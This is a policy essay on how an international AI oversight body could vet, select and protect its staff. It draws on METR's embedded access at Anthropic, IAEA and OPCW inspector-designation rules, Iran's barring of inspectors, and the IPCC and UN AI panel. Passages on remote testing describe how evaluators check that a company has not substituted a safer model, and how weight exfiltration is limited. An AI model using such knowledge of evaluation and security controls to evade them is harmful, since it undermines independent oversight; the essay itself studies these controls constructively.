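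Technical controls also protect weights better than they protect ideas. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If its developer lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave its computers, copying the model out would take 100 days, which gives the developer time to notice. No such control can stop an employee from remembering a training method, so vetting matters most for secrets that people can remember.

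In cryptography, findings can quickly become too dangerous to publish. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published both attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

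For American companies this was a sensible way to limit how many people knew. But other governments depend on the same cryptography, and the government that heard first also runs one of the world's largest code-breaking agencies. An international body in the same position would have no obvious government to tell first. If it told all its members at once, some would probably use the weakness before others had fixed it, but if it told only one, the rest would stop trusting it.

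Software researchers usually report a fault to the program's maker and publish after the maker fixes it. That doesn't work well for the fault Anthropic and OpenAI found, which is in the underlying mathematics, so users have to move to different methods. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. An international tester who made such a discovery might therefore have to keep it from their own government for many months.

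National laws could make it difficult to give an international body's staff access to secrets. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's country. A secrecy agreement with the international body would not override either law. The body's founding treaty would have to give staff legal protection, and their governments would have to respect it.

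### Assessors inside an AI company

AI companies have already begun to let outsiders see some of these secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

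METR cannot investigate people as a government can, so it relies on measures much like the OPCW's. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes background and reference checks, six levels of confidentiality, and training in which new staff practise deflecting awkward questions. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. Everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, even among people who know which company made it.

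The access led to a substantial report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could state their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the narrow categories in its October announcement. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

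Earlier reviews had lost much less to redaction. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports that spring and counted five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. It thought all five passages would have added little to the public's understanding. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) recorded no redactions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. But they worked only from a report that Anthropic wrote. Three reviews on different subjects are weak evidence of a trend, but it makes sense that assessors who see more of a company's secrets can publish a smaller share of their evidence.

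Outsiders who can't see secret evidence have to decide whether to trust the assessors. In November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said it could not give the committee the redacted material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If a national parliament can't see the evidence, other governments are likely to ask for assessors they have some reason to trust, and nationality is one obvious reason.

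*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't do the job because it has too few staff, Anthropic can end its access at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and the company's promise not to veto reports answers part of the complaint. The objection about social ties still stands, because the right to publish doesn't make METR's staff more critical of their friends.

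Investigators for an ordinary security clearance look for foreign contacts and criminal records, so they may see nothing wrong with a tester whose former colleagues now run the company under test. An international body is better placed to check for commercial conflicts of interest than for disloyalty, since it can require staff to declare shares, past employers and close relationships. Anthropic already expects its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

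Fairly few people need this much access. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is 27.5 person-weeks. An international body that carried out a similar assessment at five companies twice a year would need 275 person-weeks, or about six full-time people who each work 46 weeks a year. Gyges would reasonably call that too few, but three times as much work would still need only 18 people.

### Testing a model without its weights

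Most tests of what a model can do require only a connection to the model, which runs on the company's computers. The company can turn off the model's refusals for the tester, so that the test shows what a determined attacker might get out of it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

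Testers can also retrain a model remotely. They send training examples to the company, which trains a copy on its own machines and lets them test it. This can reveal skills that the model did not show in ordinary tests. To study the model's internal calculations, testers can send a program for the company to run and receive only the results that both sides have agreed to release. The IAEA applies the same principle to sensitive plant designs, which inspectors examine where they are kept and do not take away.

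In remote testing, a company could cheat by connecting the testers to a safer model than the one it really uses. A cryptographic hash helps detect this. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The company gives the body the model's fingerprint at the time of the test, and an inspector can later recalculate it from the weights on the company's machines. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the weights. However, a match proves only that two files are identical, so someone still has to check that the computer answering the questions has loaded the right file.

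Some dangerous information would still reach the body. If testers ask an unrestricted model how to make a virus more contagious, the answer may itself need to be kept secret. Software can score many of these answers, so most staff would see only the total scores, and a few biologists would read the answers that need human judgement.

Remote testing can greatly reduce the number of people who need vetting. Suppose that if companies sent their model weights to the body's headquarters, 150 people there would handle serious secrets, including the technicians who run its computers. With remote testing, perhaps 20 would. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 14% with 150 people and 2% with 20. Vetting that halved each person's risk would lower the 14% only to about 7%. These inputs are guesses, but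 giving fewer people access reduces the danger more than vetting would, unless the vetting were extraordinarily good.

It also makes hiring easier. The other 130 people could come from any member state without needing a clearance that rival governments would have to accept. Disputes would then concern the 20 who read the most dangerous answers or check the machines on site. Many of those machines are in the United States and China, whose governments would want a say in who enters the sites.

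## Which nationals may inspect which country

Governments can already refuse individual nuclear and chemical inspectors. Under a procedure called designation, the organisation proposes an inspector to a state, and the state accepts or refuses that person. An inspector refused by one country can still work in others, so each country in effect has its own list of people who may inspect it. A government can weaken an inspection by refusing specialists with the relevant expertise while still letting other inspectors in.

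### Consent in nuclear inspections

The IAEA's standard inspection agreement, known as INFCIRC/153, is for countries that have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Designation under this agreement has four steps:

1. The Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The state has 30 days to answer.
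3. The Director General may then designate the people the state has accepted, and the state should give them visas "as quickly as possible".
4. The state may still object to an inspector at any later time, and the Agency must then propose someone else.

Under paragraph 9 of the model text, the IAEA "shall secure the consent of the State" for every inspector. A teaching slide by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) is headed "Inspectors are approved by the inspected". The state can refuse an inspector without giving a reason. It can also delay a designation by not answering, because the Director General may designate only people the state has accepted.

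The one limit is on "repeated refusal" that would impede inspections, which the Director General can refer to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, "with a view to appropriate action". The agreement doesn't define how many refusals count as repeated or what the Board should do about them. A single refusal is arguably within the rules, even if the expert refused is irreplaceable.

Timing also favours the inspected state. Under the IAEA's model text, the Agency must name the inspectors when it announces an inspection, at least 24 hours ahead for the most sensitive plants and a week ahead for most others. The designation rules do not stop a government from withdrawing its acceptance of a named inspector before the team arrives. The Agency can carry out some routine inspections unannounced, but only with inspectors the state has already accepted.

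Under the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA wider access in countries that adopt it, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, so the older rule applies there.

### Stricter limits in chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state refuse inspectors but limits when it can do so. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW sends every member a list of proposed inspectors, who count as designated unless the state "declares its non-acceptance in writing" within 30 days. A state can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW has announced an inspection, the state "shall not seek to have removed" anyone on the team.

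Suppose a government objects to an inspector on 1 March and the OPCW announces an inspection on 10 March. The inspector can still take part, because the objection takes effect on 31 March. Under INFCIRC/153, the same inspector could be removed from the team on 1 March, the day of the objection.

| | IAEA model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| If the state doesn't answer | No designation | Designation after 30 days |
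| Later objection | At any time, with no waiting period | At any time, effective after 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | No bar | Barred for that inspection |
| Reason for refusing | Not required | Optional |
| When the Director-General refers refusals | Repeated refusal that would impede inspections | Refusals that leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the work |
| Who considers the case | Board of Governors | Executive Council |

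The OPCW's referral rule is also wider, because it covers refusals that "otherwise" hamper the work, and refusing a single essential person could do that. But in both organisations the matter goes to a group of governments, some of which may be friendly with the state that refused.

In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can ask the OPCW to inspect almost any site at short notice. The Convention automatically bars any "national of the requesting State Party or the inspected State Party" from these inspection teams. The requesting state may propose an observer instead, but the inspected state can refuse the observer.

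This rule removes the two most obvious conflicts of interest without anyone having to question an inspector's honesty. Less obvious conflicts remain, since nationals of the accuser's closest allies can still serve. The annex has no similar ban for routine inspections, where no state has accused another.

Nobody knows how well the rule would work, because no member has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

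### Iran's refusal of experienced inspectors

In the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers, Iran agreed to accept between 130 and 150 IAEA inspectors and generally to allow people from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. Iran and the United States have had no diplomatic relations since 1980, so the deal left Iran free to exclude Americans. The deal did not set a minimum number of inspectors with any particular skill.

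In September 2023 the United States, Britain, France and Germany led a call at the IAEA's Board for Iran to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Days later, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. A diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said they included every French and German member of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons. DW's *EU calls on Iran for immediate return of nuclear inspectors* (2023) cites reports that there were eight, all French or German, but a diplomat told AFP only that the eight included French and German nationals.

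In the *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023), Rafael Grossi wrote that Iran had removed "about one third of the core group" of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. They had inspected Iran's enrichment plants, which concentrate the type of uranium used in reactors and bombs, and had "unique knowledge" of the technology. Grossi condemned the decision as disproportionate but accepted that Iran's inspection agreement with the Agency "formally permitted" it.

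Iran played down the loss. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear programme, said that the IAEA still had 127 accepted inspectors and that those expelled had not visited for several years, according to Iran Daily's *IAEA inspectors expelled over their countries' hostile stances*. That December he put the number at 120, according to Iran International. Both figures are slightly below the minimum in the 2015 deal, most of which Iran had stopped observing by then.

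Both sides' figures can be right. If Iran removed eight people and 127 remained, it cut the full list by only 6%. But if the eight were a third of the core group, that group shrank from about 24 members to 16. The 2015 deal's minimum would not have prevented this loss, because it applied to the total number of inspectors. The claim that the eight had stopped visiting is harder to judge, because neither side published the inspectors' travel records.

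The formal remedy did little. Grossi told reporters in November that the barring was a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The Board took no action that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. In June 2024, about nine months after the withdrawal, the Board called on Iran for the first time to reverse the decision. Eslami replied that Iran would not change its position.

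Grossi then negotiated with Iran, which in November 2024 tentatively agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors. The Board passed another critical resolution a week later, and in December Iran refused all four, citing events before the Board's session. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the effect of the 2023 withdrawals as direct and serious, especially at the enrichment plants, but does not list specific checks that inspectors missed or did badly.

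### Access to Iran in late 2026

A far larger problem has overshadowed the dispute about individual inspectors since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA (IAEA 2025). Inspectors later returned, and Grossi (2025) told the IAEA's Board that by November 2025 they had visited many of the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

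By November 2026 inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The IAEA cannot say what has happened to Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Under its guidelines, the IAEA should check such material every month, so it has missed about 17 checks in a row.

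The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has told the Agency that talks on inspections cannot proceed while the US president threatens more attacks. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, as saying that holding Iran responsible blames the victim. The four Western governments reply that no technical obstacle remains and that the decision is Iran's.

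No designation rule could have kept inspectors at a site under bombardment. Iran's earlier refusals could still matter if inspectors return, because they will have to use damaged plants and incomplete records to work out where the uranium went. Inspectors who knew the plants before the strikes would be very useful for that, and Iran has barred some of them.

### Refusal by visa in Syria

A government can also keep out an inspector by withholding a visa. A joint statement published by the UK government in September 2023 complained that Iran had removed inspectors and denied visas to IAEA officials. In Syria, a problem with one visa delayed the work of an OPCW team.

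Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, but the declaration had gaps. The OPCW created a small team of specialists to resolve them in talks with Syrian officials. The team held its 24th round of talks in February 2021. Syria then refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the OPCW would not hold the next round without that person. The 25th round took place in autumn 2023, more than two and a half years after the 24th, with only some smaller visits and meetings in between. At its average pace from 2014 to February 2021, the team would have held eight or nine rounds in that time.

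The UN Security Council had explicitly required Syria to accept personnel whom the OPCW chose, so the OPCW had a stronger legal position than the IAEA had in Iran. Even so, sending the team without its lead expert would have shown other governments that they could choose their own investigators. The OPCW waited instead, which protected its right to choose the team but gave Syria more time.

It is unclear how much progress the refusal itself prevented. The earlier 24 rounds had left most of the questions open, so a full team might not have resolved many of them either. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites in Syria might have been linked to chemical weapons, while his government had declared fewer than 30.

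In May 2025, about a quarter of OPCW members did not clearly meet the Convention's rule on visas for inspectors, probably in most cases because of ordinary bureaucracy. Since 1997, the rule has required states to give inspectors visas that last at least two years and allow repeated entry. According to the OPCW, 144 of the 193 members did so, had promised to or required no visa. Another 29 had issued visas for a year or less, and 20 had not answered or had given incomplete information.

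### Neighbours who inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina chose the opposite design, in which Argentines inspect Brazil's nuclear facilities and Brazilians inspect Argentina's. In the 1970s and 1980s both countries had partly secret enrichment programmes, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After both returned to civilian government, their presidents visited each other's sensitive plants. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which carries out the inspections.

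ABACC has a small permanent office in Rio de Janeiro and roughly 100 inspectors, about half from Argentina and half from Brazil. Most of them work for their own country's nuclear authorities or laboratories and join ABACC's inspections for short periods. They carry out more than a hundred inspections in a typical year. ABACC's two most senior officials are always one Argentine and one Brazilian, and they swap positions every year.

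ABACC takes people from only two countries, and most of them work for a government. This would be an odd way to recruit under the paramount-consideration clause, but much of ABACC's credibility comes from nationality. An Argentine engineer understands what a Brazilian enrichment plant could produce, and Argentina would be among the first countries in danger if Brazil built a bomb, so it has good reason to send capable people.

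ABACC's record is good, in that nobody has found either country diverting nuclear material to weapons, and the agency has outlasted many changes of government. Some disputes over access have still arisen. In 2004 Brazil covered the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant with panels to protect their design, and the IAEA objected. They agreed to let inspectors see the pipes and connections around the machines but not the machines themselves.

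Several conditions helped Brazil and Argentina inspect each other through ABACC. Their facilities were similar, so each had about as much to hide and to learn as the other. Each had enough nuclear engineers to supply dozens of inspectors. If Brazil had started to refuse Argentine inspectors, Argentina could have immediately refused Brazilian ones. The two governments had also already decided to end their rivalry, and ABACC confirmed that settlement.

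The IAEA also inspects both countries and reaches its own conclusions. Two neighbours could agree to inspect each other leniently, so a purely mutual system can satisfy both of them without convincing other countries.

Mutual inspection depends on both sides continuing to want it. Under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, American and Russian officials inspected each other's forces more than 300 times. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Each side had plenty of experts and could easily retaliate, but neither was enough to restart inspections once relations had collapsed. If the United States and China inspected each other's AI sites, those inspections would depend on relations between the two governments in the same way.

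### How many specialists a body needs in reserve

Suppose an inspectorate has 40 inspectors, 8 of whom have a rare skill. A country refuses inspectors of two nationalities. Five of the specialists hold those nationalities, and no other inspectors do. The country has refused 12.5% of the inspectors but 62.5% of the specialists, leaving three specialists to cover every site there.

If the country has ten sites, and each needs four five-day visits a year by two specialists, inspections take 400 specialist-days a year. Eight specialists could do this in 50 days each, but three would need about 133 days each. If nobody can spend more than 100 days a year on site, the three can supply only 300 days, enough for 30 of the 40 visits.

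Short-notice inspections are a separate problem. Assume that each specialist is free on a given day with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, because of leave, training and work elsewhere. The chance that at least two are free is:

- 99% with eight acceptable specialists
- 96% with six
- 91% with five
- 65% with three

To be at least 95% sure it can send two specialists, a body therefore needs six whom the country accepts. Six would also be enough for the routine visits, with each specialist spending 67 days on them.

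The total it must employ depends on how its specialists are spread across nationalities. In the worst case, the country refuses the two nationalities with the most specialists. The body therefore needs six people plus twice the largest number from any one country:

| Most specialists from one country | Specialists needed | Countries they must come from, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
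| 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 |

The original staff of eight would have been large enough if each had come from a different country. A wide spread of nationalities protects competence here, although it usually conflicts with competence in recruitment. The benefit depends on having specialists from many countries. An inspectorate with staff from 80 countries could still be vulnerable if all its enrichment experts came from three.

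A body needs many more specialists if a country refuses several nationalities. To withstand the refusal of four nationalities with up to three specialists each, it would need 18. After September 2023, the IAEA team inspecting Iran apparently had no American, British, French or German members. Those four countries have large nuclear industries and supply many of the IAEA's experts. In June 2025, American, French and British nationals alone held a fifth of the agency's regular professional posts.

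The body may be unable to find the specialists it needs if only a few countries have the skill. It could train engineers from other countries, but that takes years. A seven-year tenure limit like the OPCW's would make a reserve of specialists harder to maintain, because a group of 12 would lose one or two every year.

The calculation also wrongly treats specialists as interchangeable. By the estimate above, sixteen core inspectors remained for Iran, more than the six this example requires, but Grossi described the damage as severe. An inspector who has visited a plant for ten years may notice a change that an equally skilled newcomer would miss.

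It also assumes that governments refuse whole nationalities. But because the organisations must describe each inspector's qualifications, a government could refuse the best specialists one by one, whatever their passports. Having inspectors of many nationalities would not prevent this. The treaty would need to limit refusals within each speciality. For example, a body that has ten specialists in a field and needs six could let each state refuse four.

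### The case for a right of refusal

A state has reason to want such a right, because inspectors see the layout of sensitive sites and learn who works there. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq made the fear of spying credible. Israel has killed Iranian nuclear scientists, so Iran can reasonably worry about who learns its scientists' names. In late 2026 Iran also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, which could tempt an inspector of any nationality.

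Refusing a person is also less drastic than refusing an inspection. A government that can exclude a few people it distrusts may accept a treaty it would otherwise reject. In a 2025 *Communication*, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna defended removing inspectors as a "sovereign prerogative" and argued that losing a few was minor compared with the many Iran had accepted. It added that Iran was ready to accept new inspectors, though Iran had refused four six months earlier.

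But states can easily use this right as punishment. AFP reported that Iran described the 2023 removals as retaliation for "political abuses" by the four Western governments. The inspectors worked for the IAEA and could not take instructions from those governments, so Iran in effect treated international staff as national delegates. The practice could also give inspectors a reason to soften critical findings, for fear of losing access. In June 2010, Iran objected to two inspectors ten days after the IAEA had issued a report on the country. The IAEA defended both the inspectors' impartiality and the report's accuracy in *Inspectors in Iran* (2010).

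States can often protect their secrets in other ways. Both the nuclear and the chemical rules let them send escorts with the inspectors. In a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it isn't hiding a violation. These measures work against a spy of any nationality, including one the government didn't suspect, but they don't stop an inspector from remembering faces and names.

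A limited right of refusal therefore seems better than an unlimited one or none. States could refuse a fixed number of people in each speciality without giving reasons, but only before the organisation announces an inspection. A later objection could take effect only after the state had accepted a replacement with the same skill and issued the visa, so the state could not gain time by refusing people. The organisation would need an exception for real evidence of spying, since no government will let a suspected spy keep visiting for weeks while it considers replacements.

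## Choosing a balanced panel of experts

Governments influence scientific panels when they propose candidates and sometimes when they approve the text, but no government can strike a scientist off a climate report as Iran struck inspectors off its list. Spying is a minor worry because panel members don't enter nuclear plants. Their nationalities matter mainly because governments are more likely to believe a report if people from their part of the world helped to write it.

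### How the IPCC chooses its authors

The IPCC assembles new author teams for each round of reports, which takes five to seven years. In March 2025 it asked its 195 member governments, observer organisations and its own Bureau to nominate authors for its seventh round. The Bureau is a group of 34 scientists whom the governments elect to run the work. Most scientists apply through a "national focal point", often the environment ministry or weather service. According to *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025), the focal point assesses the applications and forwards some of them.

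The Bureau then chooses a team for each chapter. In a letter to governments, the IPCC (2025) listed its criteria as the necessary expertise, geographical representation, gender balance, and a mix of newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports. Its procedures also call for each team to include at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. None of the criteria has a fixed weight. The Bureau may also appoint someone nobody nominated if it knows the person's published work. Governments therefore can't easily leave a chapter without specialists by nominating only loyal candidates.

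Coordinating lead authors organise a chapter and are responsible for all of it, while lead authors write particular sections. Review editors check that the authors have dealt properly with comments from outside experts and governments. Lead authors can also ask for short passages from other specialists, who don't go through the nomination process. The official totals count a review editor and a coordinating lead author as one expert each, so, like a headcount of UN staff, they don't reflect rank.

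In August 2025 the IPCC (2025) announced that it had appointed 664 of 3,771 nominees, or about one in six. They come from 111 countries, and 51% are from developing countries and countries with economies in transition (mostly former communist states), up from 44% in the sixth round. Much of this increase comes from appointing fewer authors from developed countries. The IPCC appointed 721 people in the sixth round, so the number from developing and transition countries rose only from about 317 to 339, while the number from developed countries fell from about 404 to 325. Women's share rose from 33% to 46%.

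At the nomination stage, a ministry's focal point can leave out a scientist without explaining why, a power that outsiders rarely see. Observer organisations can also nominate candidates. In February 2025 the Trump administration pulled out of an IPCC meeting and told federal scientists to stop work on the assessment. American universities with observer status then worked together, with help from the American Geophysical Union, to nominate candidates themselves. Tandon counts 55 authors at American institutions, down from 74 in the previous round but still second only to the UK's 59. The observer route kept university experts in the process, but most of those from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, were lost. NOAA had eight authors last time and now has one, who has since retired.

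In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures at the request of the UN and the IPCC. Critics had found errors in the IPCC's 2007 report, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. In *Climate Change Assessments*, the Council's committee noted that some governments failed to nominate their best scientists, either because they didn't know who they were or because politics mattered more to them. It recommended formal criteria for choosing lead authors and a conflict-of-interest policy. It also wanted regional chapters to use local experts, along with outsiders who had something essential to add.

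The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy the next year and has checked all 664 new authors under it. Its selection criteria are still so broad that an outsider can't tell why the Bureau preferred one nominee to another. The glacier error is also a reason not to expect too much from selection. It appeared in the chapter on Asia, whose four coordinating lead authors came from China, India, Japan and the Philippines, and the committee found that the authors had not followed up reviewers' doubts about the date. Handling those comments better would probably have done more to prevent the error than choosing authors from different countries.

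### Citizenship and place of work

The IPCC's authors look more balanced by citizenship than by workplace. Tandon's analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief found that half of the 664 authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but only 280, or 42%, work there. That 42% is still the highest share for any of the IPCC's main assessments. Tandon can't make the same comparison for citizenship because the IPCC did not publish it in earlier rounds.

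The gap can be much larger for a single country. Of the 59 authors who work in the UK, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India. Saudi institutions employ 13 authors, but only five authors are Saudi citizens. If authors are counted by where they work, a wealthy country can raise its total by hiring foreign scientists. The choice of measure probably also explains why Tandon counts 90 countries while the IPCC counts 111.

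Whether to balance a panel by citizenship or by place of work depends on the purpose of the balance. A government that fears its rivals are writing the report will look at citizenship, although a compatriot who left twenty years ago may not reassure it much. Place of work is a better guide to pressure from employers, and usually to knowledge of local conditions, such as how farmers in Kenya cope with drought. The IPCC sensibly publishes both for every author. Publishing only citizenship would be misleading, because scientists from the global south have told Carbon Brief that they often find it easier to apply through northern institutions.

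Even an author's place of work may be a poor guide to how they think. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) traced the careers of the people who wrote the 2014 volume on cutting emissions. American and British institutions had trained a large share of them, and a small group regularly wrote papers together. Corbera and colleagues doubted that recruiting from more countries would broaden the range of views as much as people had assumed. The study measured training and co-authorship, not drafting, so it can't show that the small group got its way in any particular paragraph.

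For *Climate for women in climate science*, Gay-Antaki and Liverman (2018) surveyed more than 100 women who had written for the IPCC. Many described good experiences, but some felt that colleagues didn't listen to them, and attributed this to their nationality, race or command of English as well as their gender. The survey relied on the women's own accounts and didn't test whether their chapters would have come out differently if colleagues had listened. But the accounts are consistent with the practical conditions of the work. A lead author typically does several months of unpaid work and travels to several meetings. The IPCC has warned that it can't guarantee travel money for authors from developing countries, who still count towards the 51% if they miss the meetings.

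### How the UN's AI panel got its nationality rule

The UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's size at 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. It publishes an annual report, and shorter briefs when it sees a need, but may not recommend particular policies. No more than two members may have the same nationality, and no more than two may come from the same employer or institution.

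The limit on nationality disappeared for a while during the negotiations:

| | June 2025 draft | July 2025 draft | Final text, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two members per nationality | yes | no | yes |
| At most two members per affiliation | no | yes | yes |
| "Due consideration" for governments' nominees | yes | no | yes |
| Account of countries' different levels of technology | no | yes | yes |

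The June draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* would have allowed five employees of one company to join the panel if each had a different nationality. The July draft would have allowed twenty Americans from ten universities to join. The final text is better than either draft on this point because it limits how many members can share a nationality and how many can share an affiliation.

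The drafts don't show who asked for each change, but Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the underlying dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). He writes that his side wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its members, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final wording looks like a compromise, since governments may nominate people but the UN Secretary-General draws up the list.

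The nationality limit affects China and the United States far more than any other country. If first degrees are a rough guide to citizenship, about two thirds of the leading AI researchers are Chinese or American, but they can hold at most four of the 40 seats. The limit lowers the panel's ability less than those figures suggest, because 2,600 people applied. If the applicants had the same mix of nationalities as the leading researchers, the loss under the selection model would be roughly 0.3 standard deviations per member.

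### The vote on the members

The UN invited applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Staff of the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General Guterres announced his 40 choices on 4 February 2026 (IISD, 2026), and the General Assembly appointed them about a week later.

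The United States insisted on a recorded vote. The result was 117 to 2; the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained (UN, 2026). China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 member states took no part.

The United States objected mostly to the panel's existence, so a change in membership would hardly have met its objection. The US delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. This complaint has more merit, because although the UN published its criteria and named the reviewing bodies, it has given no public account of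 how they ranked the candidates or how much a government's nomination helped. Governments then had about a week to examine forty names.

Ukraine objected to one person, the Russian nominee Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian state institutions. Neznamov chairs Russia's AI ethics commission and is a managing director at Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Ukraine's delegate exaggerated his role by saying he managed the bank, but his main employer is state-controlled. The Assembly voted on all forty names together, so Ukraine couldn't reject him without voting against the other 39. The OPCW's designation rules are more flexible because they let a state refuse one inspector and accept the rest.

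Other members have similar commercial conflicts. Four work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, all of which build or sell AI systems that the panel has to assess. Each works for a different company, so the limit of two members per affiliation didn't affect them. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but a conflict does not disqualify them. Excluding company employees would reduce the conflicts, but the panel would lose some first-hand knowledge of how the companies train their models.

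### Who the forty members are

The panel's 40 members have 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Nineteen members are women. Eight members are from Africa, four are from Latin America and the Caribbean, and fifteen are from the UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

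Counting members by employer rather than citizenship gives a different result, as it does at the IPCC. According to the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, seven members have their main affiliation with an American university or, in one case, Salesforce in California. Only two of the seven are American. The others are the panel's only members from Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal. Including the employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, ten members have their main job with an American university or an American-owned company, which is 25% of the panel, although Americans hold only 5% of the seats. Both Chinese members work in China. At least four of the eight Africans hold professorships in Europe or North America, although one of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, also co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso.

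The members' fields are just as varied. The panel has specialists in machine learning, language processing and the design of software for human users. It also has a philosopher, an expert on children's rights online, a physician and a physicist who studies radiation in space. Only two of the forty biographies mention AI safety or "alignment", which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They belong to Qinghua Lu, who works on responsible AI at Australia's national science agency, and Maximilian Nickel, who leads alignment research at Meta.

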